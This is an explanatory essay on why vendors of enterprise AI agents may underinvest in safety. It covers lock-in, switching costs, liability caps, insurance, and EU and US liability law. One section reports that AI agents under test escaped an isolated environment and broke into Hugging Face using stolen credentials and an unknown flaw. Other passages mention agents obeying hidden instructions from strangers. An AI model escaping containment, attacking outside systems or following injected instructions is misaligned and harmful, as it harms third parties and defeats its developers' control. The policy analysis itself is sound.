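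Existing customers have some protection if the vendor is still trying to attract new ones. A vendor can easily offer newcomers a lower price, but maintaining a safer agent just for them would be awkward, so if new buyers check safety, existing customers benefit too. This protection is weak when most companies already have the vendor's suite, because the vendor has few new buyers left to attract.

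### What ties a company to its agent

How much it costs to leave depends on what the company is leaving. The insurer might keep its software and change only the model inside the agent, or it might replace the whole suite:

| What ties the insurer | Change of model | Change of suite |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors to mail, claims records and payments | Usually stay in place | Need rebuilding |
| Permissions for each agent | Stay, but need testing with the new model | Need rebuilding, for staff as well as agents |
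| Stored context, such as instructions, corrections and notes on past cases | Mostly stays, though some instructions need rewriting | Moves only if the old vendor exports it and the new one can use it |
| Staff habits | Change a little | Change for mail and documents too |
| Contract terms | Often unaffected | May require waiting for expiry or paying twice |

Switching models can take almost no effort, as when an employee picks a different one in Copilot. It takes more work for a company that has built its own agents, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. In a16z's 2025 survey, technology chiefs complained that switching was getting harder as agents took on longer chains of steps, since a new model could disrupt any step.

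Replacing the agent but keeping the suite falls somewhere in between. The insurer's mail stays where it is, but somebody has to connect the new agent to it and decide what the agent may do. A hurried administrator may give the new agent too much access or forget to delete the old one's credentials. Moving to a safer agent could therefore increase the chance of an incident for the first few months, and a cautious security team would count that risk as part of the $300.

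Stored context is the switching cost most likely to grow. In its May document on Microsoft, the CMA noted that features that learn from use become more valuable the longer customers use them. A claims agent that has learned from three years of corrections makes fewer everyday mistakes than a new agent would. If this raised the cost of leaving from $300 to $600 a seat, the incumbent could impose up to $200 of extra harm a year. Although the insurer would see a more reliable agent, the vendor would have less reason to make improvements that the insurer wouldn't notice.

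### How rarely business customers leave

The best evidence on switching comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and storage from firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of British customers changed provider each year. Many of those who stayed thought the costs of moving outweighed the benefits. Providers charged fees for moving data out (egress fees), which most affected small customers and those with a lot of stored data. Services also differed in their features and interfaces, and staff trained on one provider's cloud couldn't easily work on another's.

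A low rate of switching can also mean that customers are content, and the CMA reported that customers credited the providers with quality and innovation. But it found that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is hard to explain if customers could easily leave. Large customers often used more than one cloud, though most of their spending stayed with one. Using a second cloud may be a more realistic way to discipline a vendor than leaving, because a company can send its next project elsewhere without moving the old ones.

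The investigation also concluded that customers were "unable or unwilling" to give up several Microsoft programs, including Windows Server and the office suites. In 2026 the CMA turned to those programs directly. Initial evidence suggested that Microsoft had held shares above 70% for several products for years, according to *Getting down to business*, an account by the law firm Macfarlanes. The CMA's May 2026 notice listed the difficulties of using a competitor's security product with the rest of Microsoft's software, such as retraining staff, redesigning security procedures and building technical connections. It also cited the European Commission's remark in the Teams case that contracts, typically three years long, made it hard to switch promptly. The CMA gave these as reasons for investigating, and Microsoft had disputed the Commission's preliminary conclusions.

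When the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in October, it said the company's strength came from "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). These barriers include commercial practices and the advantages of integration, according to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, were "open and interoperable".

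Universities and colleges show how both statements can be true. Jisc, the agency that provides digital services to British higher education, reports a December 2025 survey in its submission *CMA Microsoft Business Software Ecosystem Investigation*. Of the institutions that responded, 74% said that moving away from Microsoft, even partly, was not viable, 15% thought it might be possible, and only 8% considered it viable. Yet many also used other companies' products, such as Google's suite or specialist security tools.

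Staff at these institutions said adoption was gradual. A university starts with email, then adds file storage, device management and security tools because they come with the licence and are easier to justify than a separate purchase. Each step may be sensible, but a university that later prefers a specialist's product often has to buy it while still paying for Microsoft's version in the package. Jisc stresses that the institutions aren't necessarily dissatisfied and that many value the security features. Jisc helps manage the sector's licensing agreement with Microsoft, so it knows the subject well but has an interest in better terms.

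The same may happen with agents. Only 35% of the institutions had approved any AI tool other than Microsoft's, while 26% had approved none and 38% weren't yet evaluating alternatives. A university that has tried only one agent can hardly know whether another would be safer.

### What the EU's Data Act changes

The European Union has tried to lower these costs by law. Its Data Act covers all kinds of cloud services, including office suites and agents that run in a vendor's cloud, and its rules on switching have applied since 12 September 2025. A vendor can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts a move. The vendor then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must also hand over the customer's data in a form that other software can read. Until 12 January 2027 vendors may charge only what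 the switch costs them, and from that date they may not charge for switching at all.

The Act covers only some of the ties. Vendors may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Providers of raw computing power have to help customers get equivalent results from their new provider, but the vendor of an office suite mostly has to offer open interfaces and export the data. The right to export also excludes the vendor's trade secrets. The insurer could clearly take its claims files, but a vendor might argue that it owns part of what its agent has learned from them. The staff would still have to learn new software, which no law can prevent. If fees and data transfer make up $60 of the $300 it costs to leave, removing them cuts the extra harm the insurer will tolerate from $100 a year to $80.

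Britain has relied more on persuasion. In March 2026 the CMA chose not to open formal investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called a surprise. Both companies had offered changes on egress fees and interoperability, but the CMA said customers needed further help to switch or to use several clouds. In October it reviewed what the two had done and again concluded that more was possible. Microsoft's *Fact sheet* maintains that the company had already removed barriers worldwide, and points to Azure Arc, its product for managing resources across several companies' clouds from one place.

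### Where buyers do move

The market for AI models has been far less settled. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of enterprise use fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, but VentureBeat's 2026 surveys also found that the market leader changed several times in a few months.

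Even here, only 11% of buyers in Menlo's survey had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor. In a growing market, shares can change quickly even if few customers leave, because new spending goes to a different firm. A model developer therefore has to worry about its reputation with new customers even if its current ones stay. Menlo found that buyers who did switch wanted better performance, so the survey doesn't show that they would switch for safety.

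Some companies have also replaced business software because of AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that it had dropped Salesforce and would drop Workday, which makes personnel software. Klarna's chief executive later explained that the company had brought its scattered data together in its own system, so that AI could use it, and had bought some replacements from other vendors. Many people had thought that AI had replaced both products. Klarna had plenty of engineers and a chief executive who wanted to make a point, so the insurer would probably find replacing its software harder.

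Leaving an office suite is possible too. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's mail software to open-source programs in 2025. Its government estimated the one-off investment for 2026 at €9 million, about €300 for each of its roughly 30,000 employees, compared with more than €15 million a year in licence fees. By those figures the move pays for itself within a year, but the state wanted independence from foreign suppliers and had prepared for years. Neither Klarna nor Schleswig-Holstein left because of a safety failure.

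### Future profits as a reason for care

Switching costs also have a more encouraging side. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) argued that sellers keep promises about quality that no court could enforce because honest sellers earn a profit on each future sale and would lose it if cheated customers stopped buying. A seller whose price only just covers costs has no such profit to lose, so a buyer may do well to pay more. In their model, every customer learns of any cheating and leaves.

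Customers of business software don't all hear the news, and few of them leave. With those two changes, Klein and Leffler's argument becomes a condition. Skimping on safety does not pay if:

chance of discovery × share of customers who then leave × value of future profits > saving

Suppose a start-up and an incumbent could each save $50 a seat by neglecting safety for a year. The start-up makes a profit of $30 a seat, as the careful vendor did in the earlier example. The incumbent charges $50 more, half of what its customers' switching costs allow, and makes $80 a seat. At an interest rate of 10%, a lasting profit is worth ten times its yearly amount.

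| Per seat | Start-up | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 50% | 50% |
| Customers who then leave | 50% | 5% |
| Value of future profits | $300 | $800 |
| Expected loss from skimping | $75 | $20 |
| Saving from skimping | $50 | $50 |
| Departures needed to make care pay | 33% | 12.5% |

The start-up stays careful and the incumbent doesn't, although the incumbent has much more to lose. Incumbency raises the value of future profits, but lock-in reduces the share of customers who leave after a scandal, and in this example lock-in has the larger effect. If one in eight of the incumbent's customers left, being careful would be profitable for the incumbent too.

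It is reasonable for so many customers to stay. A careless vendor causes $70 of extra harm a seat each year, but after one incident customers may see only a 50% chance that the vendor is careless and will remain so. They then expect $35 of extra harm a year, which is less than the $50 a year they would still lose by leaving.

Customers who stay after a scandal can also cost the vendor money by using it to demand better terms. If the incumbent had to give each of them a one-off credit of about $65 a seat, its expected loss would rise from $20 to just over $50, and skimping would no longer be profitable. Large customers can threaten to leave more credibly than small ones, so they would probably get most of the credits.

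People disagree about whether selling an agent in a suite makes the vendor more careful, and the answer depends on whether customers would punish the whole suite for the agent's failure. If they would, one disastrous agent could endanger the profits from mail, spreadsheets and security tools as well, as those who trust large vendors argue. But the cheapest response for an angry customer, such as an insurer, is to switch off only the agent. If the agent came in a package, the vendor then loses no revenue until renewal.

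Making it easier to leave doesn't necessarily make vendors more careful either, because it also reduces the profits they stand to lose. Suppose a reform raises the share of customers who would leave from 5% to 15%, but stronger competition cuts the value of the incumbent's future profits from $800 to $250. The incumbent's expected loss from skimping falls slightly, from $20 to $18.75. If profits fell only to $500, the expected loss would rise to $37.50. A reform makes vendors more careful only if departures rise by a larger factor than profits fall.

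None of this helps if nobody discovers the failure, which may happen when an agent wrongly rejects claims. With a 5% chance of discovery, even the start-up would expect to lose only $7.50, though half its customers would leave if they found out.

### Whose wishes the vendor follows

A vendor with market power may provide too little safety even when every customer can see it. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence 1975) shows why. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can raise it after an improvement only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer, the one closest to giving up the product. But the improvement's value to customers as a whole depends on what it is worth to the average buyer, who may value it more.

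Suppose a vendor could add a second model that checks each of its agent's actions, at a cost of $20 a seat. Three customers want one seat each and would pay at most:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $110 | $160 |
| Insurer | $105 | $145 |
| Advertising agency | $100 | $106 |

Without the check, the vendor charges each customer $100 and earns $300. If it adds the check and keeps all three customers, it can charge only $106 each and earns $258 after costs. It could give up the agency and charge the other two $145 each, but that would earn only $250. The vendor therefore leaves the check out, even though the three customers together value it at $96 and providing it to them would cost $60.

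The vendor could avoid this by selling the check as a premium feature to the hospital and the insurer, as vendors already do with logs.

Spence's argument can also work the other way. If the buyer closest to leaving cares more than average about safety, the vendor provides more of it than its other customers would pay for. For office suites, the marginal buyers may be small firms that could manage with something cheaper, in which case safety suffers. Or they may be governments such as Schleswig-Holstein's, which have the staff to run their own systems and dislike depending on a foreign company. A vendor worried about losing them has a reason to improve security for everyone. Customers who can't leave have little influence in either case, however much they care about safety.

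### What customers did after breaches and outages

The condition depends heavily on how many customers leave after a failure, and most studies find that few do. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon et al., 2016), a RAND survey, found that 11% of people whose data a company had lost stopped dealing with it. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (IBM and the Ponemon Institute, 2019) put the loss of customers beyond the normal rate after a breach at 3.9% on average, though it relied on what the companies reported. In the example, 12.5% of the incumbent's customers would have to leave for it to have reason to be careful, so neither figure is high enough. If discovery were certain, the threshold would fall to 6.25%, and a loss of 11% would be enough.

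Customers who stay may still spend less. *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) studied a retailer that lost customers' data through one of its sales channels. Affected customers cut their spending, but many moved to the retailer's other channels, and its most loyal customers were the most forgiving. The insurer might similarly stop using an agent after an incident but keep buying other software from the same vendor.

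These studies mostly concern shoppers and other consumers, who can switch sellers easily. Business software vendors should lose even fewer customers, and the aftermath of the SolarWinds attack fits this. In 2020, as many as 18,000 customers installed an update to the company's network management software in which hackers had hidden malicious code. About nine in ten customers whose maintenance contracts came up for renewal in 2021 renewed them.

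Microsoft's case tests the condition for a very large incumbent. Customers did not leave in large numbers after the theft of government emails in 2023 or the official review that criticised the company for it. Its revenue grew by 16% in the year to June 2024 and by 15% the year after, to the $281.7 billion that the CMA cites. Growth in other products could hide some lost customers, but the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats also rose.

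Yet Microsoft changed its behaviour. In November 2023 it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve the security of its own systems. In May 2024 Nadella told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, and the company tied part of its top executives' pay to security. By September 2024 Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme.

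Microsoft's future profits may be so large that even a small risk of losing customers justified the programme. The part of the company that includes Office earned an operating profit of roughly $70 billion in the year to June 2025. Valued at ten times yearly profit, a permanent loss of 1% of that would cost Microsoft about $7 billion. At an assumed $250,000 each, 34,000 engineers cost $8.5 billion a year. The programme would therefore cover the cost of a year's work if it prevented the permanent loss of about 1.2% of customers.

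But Nadella gave employees that instruction when Congress was about to question Microsoft's president, so the company may have been responding to the government more than to ordinary buyers. The timing also fits poorly with Klein and Leffler's argument, because Microsoft's profits were enormous before 2023 too, and they hadn't been enough to make it replace an old key.

CrowdStrike is a better test of what ordinary business customers do, because its failure was public and nobody doubted who was responsible. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update to help its program recognise new kinds of attack. The program was built to take 20 pieces of information, but the update referred to a 21st, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had never tested the extra field. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair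 many of the crashed computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike had released the update to all its customers at once. A staged release, starting with a few computers, would probably have caught the fault, but it would also have delayed protection against new attacks for everyone else. Afterwards the company introduced staged releases and let customers decide when to install such updates.

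CrowdStrike lost very few customers. It reported that it had kept 97% of its existing subscription revenue in the quarter to October 2024, less than half a percentage point down on the previous quarter. Its recurring revenue grew by 23% in the year to January 2025, down from 34% the year before, though growth had already been slowing. Its share price fell by more than a third within a few weeks and recovered over the following months.

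Customers may have stayed with CrowdStrike for reasons other than lock-in. They could reasonably think that it was still good at stopping attacks, and that such a public embarrassment would keep it from making the same mistake again. Replacing a security program on thousands of computers is also risky. And CrowdStrike probably hadn't calculated that skipping staged releases was worth the risk. The condition describes a vendor that knows what it is risking, and CrowdStrike seems not to have known.

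CrowdStrike paid mainly by offering customers extra products and flexible terms, which it expected to reduce subscription revenue by about $60 million over the following two quarters. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash had cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The concessions came to about 1% of that, and they went to CrowdStrike's customers, not to the passengers whose flights Delta had cancelled.

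## Who pays when an agent does harm

Some passengers who lost flights in the CrowdStrike crash sued the company, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in 2025, holding that an airline deregulation law overrode their claims. The passengers had not bought CrowdStrike's software, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a better product. AI agents can also harm people who had no say in choosing them. A company buying an agent has little reason to pay for the safety of those outsiders, even if it knows exactly how safe each agent is.

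### A safer agent that isn't worth buying

Suppose an insurer can buy a safer claims agent that costs $40 more per seat each year and prevents $100 of expected harm. The insurer would have borne $30 of that harm, mostly in investigations, repairs and overpaid claims, and the vendor would have borne $5 in credits and lost renewals. The other $65 would have fallen on outsiders, such as claimants whose medical details leaked or whose valid claims the agent rejected. Preventing $100 of harm for $40 is worthwhile overall, but the insurer would be spending $40 to save itself $30, so it declines even if it believes every figure.

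The vendor could cut the extra charge to $35, because it saves $5 itself, but that is still more than $30. A more generous contract doesn't help either. If the vendor agreed to cover $20 of the insurer's losses, the two companies would still save only $35 between them. The sum changes only if outsiders can make one of them pay:

| | Buyer's share | Vendor's share | Outsiders' share | Joint gain if the buyer can see the improvement | Vendor's gain if the buyer can't |
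|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | $30 | $5 | $65 | −$5 | −$35 |
| Vendor covers $20 of the buyer's losses | $10 | $25 | $65 | −$5 | −$15 |
| Vendor also has to pay outsiders $45 | $10 | $70 | $20 | $40 | $30 |

When the buyer can't see a safety improvement, the vendor can't charge for it, so the vendor counts only the harm it would have to pay for. Liability to outsiders makes somebody count the outsiders' losses, and it gives the vendor a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on what buyers know.

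If the vendor paid for every leak, the insurer would have less reason to limit its agent's access, even though it decides which files the agent can open. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior suggests that model developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

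### The terms vendors offer

Under vendors' standard contracts, whoever is harmed bears most of the loss. Anthropic's business terms limit each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, part of an archive of companies' terms. The archive lists similar clauses at 285 of 352 platforms. ConductAtlas also quotes a 12-month cap from Cohere, which sells models and agents to businesses.

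OpenAI's liability cap is also 12 months' fees, and disputes go to arbitration rather than court, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may never hear of a failure. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the company's promises to indemnify customers against claims brought by others (ConductAtlas reproduces the clause).

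At $30 per seat per month, a company with 1,000 seats pays $360,000 a year. If its agent leaked customers' files and the company lost $5 million, it could recover about 7% under a cap of one year's fees, and less if much of the loss was lost business. Caps tied to fees also protect a vendor more when it sells its agent cheaply. Microsoft's general customer agreement has long limited liability for a subscription to 12 months' payments for the product concerned, and to $5,000 for free products. If an agent is included in a suite at no separate charge, the two sides could easily disagree about which limit applies.

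Vendors have been much more generous about copyright. Since January 2024, Anthropic has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of Claude and to pay any judgment or approved settlement, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. OpenAI's *Service Terms* indemnify enterprise customers against claims over the model's output. Microsoft made a similar promise for Copilot in 2023. These promises show that vendors will accept responsibility for harm to outsiders when customers are worried enough. Copyright owners were already suing AI companies, and customers' lawyers knew that their own companies might be next. An insurance claimant whom an agent wrongly rejects is far less likely to sue, so the insurer has less reason to ask the vendor for protection against such claims.

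The contracts are vaguer about who is responsible for what an agent does. xAI, which makes the model Grok, holds enterprise customers responsible for everything they or their users do in their accounts. That wording fits employees who log in with passwords better than an agent that follows a stranger's hidden instructions. ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which Anthropic's business customers must indemnify it against third parties' claims about the data they enter or about prohibited uses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also disclaim responsibility for other companies' features that customers use through its service, and an agent may depend on several of them. Its consumer terms, which don't cover business products, say more directly that users are responsible for all "Actions".

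### What a customer can negotiate

Large customers can often negotiate better terms than the published ones, such as a higher liability cap for data breaches, while a small clinic accepts the published terms. Market power doesn't necessarily make the terms worse. Even a monopolist would gain by offering a clause worth $10 to every customer if it cost $6 to provide, because it could raise the price by $10. But it can do so only if customers know what the clause is worth, and few can estimate how often an agent will leak files. Buyers who overlook the clause won't pay extra for it, so the vendor keeps the cap.

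Being a large customer didn't help Delta much. The airline says the CrowdStrike crash cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike says their contract caps its liability in the "single-digit millions", less than 2% of that. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims including gross negligence, which could let it recover more than the cap.

Buying an agent as part of a suite weakens a customer's position further, because refusing the agent's terms may mean reopening the contract for the customer's email and files. The insurer could demand much more from a start-up that badly wanted its business, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank can't cover a $50 million loss, even if it has promised to. Microsoft could easily pay, which gives large vendors a real advantage if the customer can get them to make the same promise.

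### How insurance could put a price on safety

A hospital that can't judge how safe an agent is might still notice what it costs to insure. Suppose an incident costs a hospital with 1,000 seats $2 million. At the earlier incident rates of 2% a year for a careful vendor and 6% for a careless one, the hospital's expected loss is $40,000 or $120,000 a year. An underwriter that knew these rates would charge about $80 a seat less to cover the safer agent, before adding its own costs and profit. The careful vendor spends only $50 a seat more on safety, so the hospital would save money by choosing it.

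The underwriter, though, would need incident reports from many customers, the number of customers who had no incident, and details of what each agent can read and do. It would also have to notice when a vendor changed the model, because past losses might then be a poor guide to future ones. A hospital with full cover might become careless about permissions, so the policy would need a deductible or conditions on how the hospital runs the agent.

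Shared weaknesses also make the risk harder to insure. The 1,000 companies in the earlier example shared one agent and a 5% yearly chance of attack. If an attack costs each company $2 million, the average loss is $100 million a year, but the underwriter has to be able to pay $2 billion in a year when an attack happens. It can charge for holding that much capital in reserve, limit its total payout or refuse coverage.

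Some insurers have been preparing to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that the country's new product liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

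Some insurers have begun to sell separate policies for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched one that could cover losses if a chatbot's accuracy fell from, say, 95% to 85%. Such policies, and those that AIUC sells alongside its certificate, could give underwriters the loss records they lack, but the market is young and there have been few claims to show whether the policies are priced correctly.

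Even if premiums matched risk exactly, the insurer in the $100 example would not have enough reason to buy the safer agent. Its premiums would fall by only about $30, because a policy covers only losses that the policyholder would otherwise bear. Underwriters will charge for harm to outsiders only if outsiders can successfully claim for it.

### New European rules

From 9 December 2026, companies that sell software in the EU are strictly liable for some of the harm it causes, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product, and its preamble extends this to AI systems and cloud-based software.

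Several of its rules suit agents well. A vendor whose agent is defective owes the victim full compensation even if an attacker also contributed to the harm. If the defect lies in the model, the victim can claim from its developer as well as from the vendor that built it into an agent. Neither company can limit its liability to the victim by contract. Vendors may also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. That evidence could include test results the vendor has never published.

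But the Directive covers few of the losses that business agents are likely to cause. It covers only losses suffered by human beings, so the insurer cannot claim for its own. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used for work. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. Someone whose insurance claim the agent wrongly rejects therefore loses money but has no claim under the Directive. They might have one if the rejection delayed an operation and their health suffered.

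Under the Directive, an agent also isn't defective solely because a safer rival exists. Agents already on the market stay under the old law unless the vendor substantially modifies them, and lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the model counts.

Each country also has to pass its own law to implement the Directive. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until Austria passes a law, victims there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company.

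The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

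The Cyber Resilience Act covers reporting rather than compensation. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

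These reports could help authorities see patterns that no single customer can, but they don't go into a public register that buyers could search. The Act also concerns security, so a vendor doesn't have to report that its agent keeps misreading policies. It generally leaves out standalone cloud services, though it covers cloud functions that a program can't work without. Even EchoLeak might not have required a report, because nobody is known to have exploited it.

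### What American courts have decided

American victims mostly have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is reasonable if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Unlike the insurer, the court counts the harm to everyone. In the $100 example, B is $40 and PL is $100, so a vendor that knowingly left out the improvement would be negligent.

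The test is hard to use in practice because a victim has to find out which precaution the vendor left out, and can't tell from the product whether it was tested for two weeks or six. Woods and Moore point out that companies run so many security controls together that it is very hard to prove which one caused a loss. Even under strict liability, the victim would still have to show that the agent caused the harm. American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

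The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, nonetheless pleads strict liability as well as negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Two earlier cases show how courts could hold software vendors responsible for harm. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs and sued Workday, alleging that the software employers used to screen applicants discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that discrimination law could apply directly to Workday because it acted on the employers' behalf. Workday denies discriminating, and the judge did not decide whether it had. In 2025 a Florida judge let a mother bring product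 liability claims over her son's suicide against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims.

Victims may find it easier to sue the company they dealt with. Axios reports that patients have sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems improperly denied them care. If such suits succeed, buyers will bear more of the cost of harm, so it will make sense for them to pay more for a safer agent.

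### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Tech Policy Press) reports that around 700 agents took part.

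Hugging Face had not bought these agents, so no contract promised it compensation. The EU's new Directive would not have helped either, because companies cannot claim under it and it exempts makers that have neither marketed a product nor put it into service. OpenAI's customers could not have prevented the attack by choosing a safer agent, since the agents were experimental and not for sale. They could punish OpenAI afterwards by switching to another supplier, but a company comparing finished products has no particular reason to ask how their makers run tests.

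Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would not sue "at this time" and called for changes to the law, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. The law professor Gabriel Weil said in the same article that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an agent very differently. Calo thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. Future victims may have an easier time in civil cases, he said, because it is now harder for a developer to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

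A lawsuit might not have won Hugging Face much money. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, described the data known to have been taken by late July as fairly benign, mainly answers to a test of hacking skills. Damages depend on the harm that occurred, so a lucky developer pays little even when the harm could have been much worse.

A government can sue even if it has lost nothing. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued for public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of models it was testing, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times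 during tests but refused to give investigators full details.

California objects that other people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is the legal version of the argument about the $65 share. The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. It is not seeking damages for Hugging Face, but deterrence depends less on who receives the money than on how much OpenAI expects to pay.

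OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the incident by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office, a claim the complaint disputes.

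Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so OpenAI is right that the problem isn't unique to it, but that would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't either.

OpenAI's view of regulation has also shifted. In April it backed a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm, according to Tech Newsday. By August it wanted California to strengthen an AI safety law it had lobbied against the year before, Fortune (2026) reported. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

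### Would strict liability protect incumbents?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model bill (2026) that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable. It would also void contracts that force others to indemnify those developers, so that a powerful developer couldn't pass the cost to its customers.

Critics worry that liability would strengthen the largest companies. In an older essay on software security, Adam Shostack relayed the objection that large companies can more easily influence, and then comply with, the industry standards that limit their liability. He added that liability could keep new, cheaper competitors out of mature markets. For agents, a $50 million judgment could bankrupt a specialist vendor, while a suite vendor could pay it from a few hours' revenue. Customers might then choose the suite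 vendor because it would survive a lawsuit, whatever they thought of its agent.

The part of the objection about standards applies more to negligence than to strict liability. Under negligence, a vendor that can escape liability by following "standard practice" gains from writing the standard, but under strict liability it pays for the harm either way. Strict liability could also help a careful newcomer. If vendors had to pay for all the harm in the $100 example, a careless one would pay $100 more per seat in damages, while a careful one would spend $40 more on safety. The careful vendor could charge up to $60 less and win customers who had never thought about safety.

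Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small companies. California's safety law applies its main duties to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Under the EU's Directive, a large vendor that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to reclaim damages from that company, though victims can still sue the small company directly.

Exempting small companies has a drawback, because their agents can do a lot of damage too. Bankruptcy already partly exempts them. A start-up with $5 million in assets and a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm creates an expected loss of $5 million, but expects to pay only $500,000 of it. Compulsory insurance would charge the start-up for the rest in advance.

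*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. One gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and the other is a scheme that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. Immunity would make a lenient auditor even more valuable to a careless vendor. A compensation scheme would pay victims quickly, but it would encourage care only if unsafe vendors had to contribute more.

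Compulsory insurance and a compensation scheme with varying contributions both require someone to tell safe vendors from unsafe ones. An incumbent with thousands of customers has a record that an underwriter can study. A careful start-up has almost no record, so it may have to pay the same premium as a careless one until it can prove it is safer.

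## What buyers say about safety and what they do

Careful vendors would win business more easily if buyers were already looking for safe agents. In surveys from 2026, executives said security was at or near the top of their reasons for choosing an agent. Yet many companies let several agents share one password, or plan to let agents change live software without human review.

### Wanting safety, paying for it and insisting on a minimum

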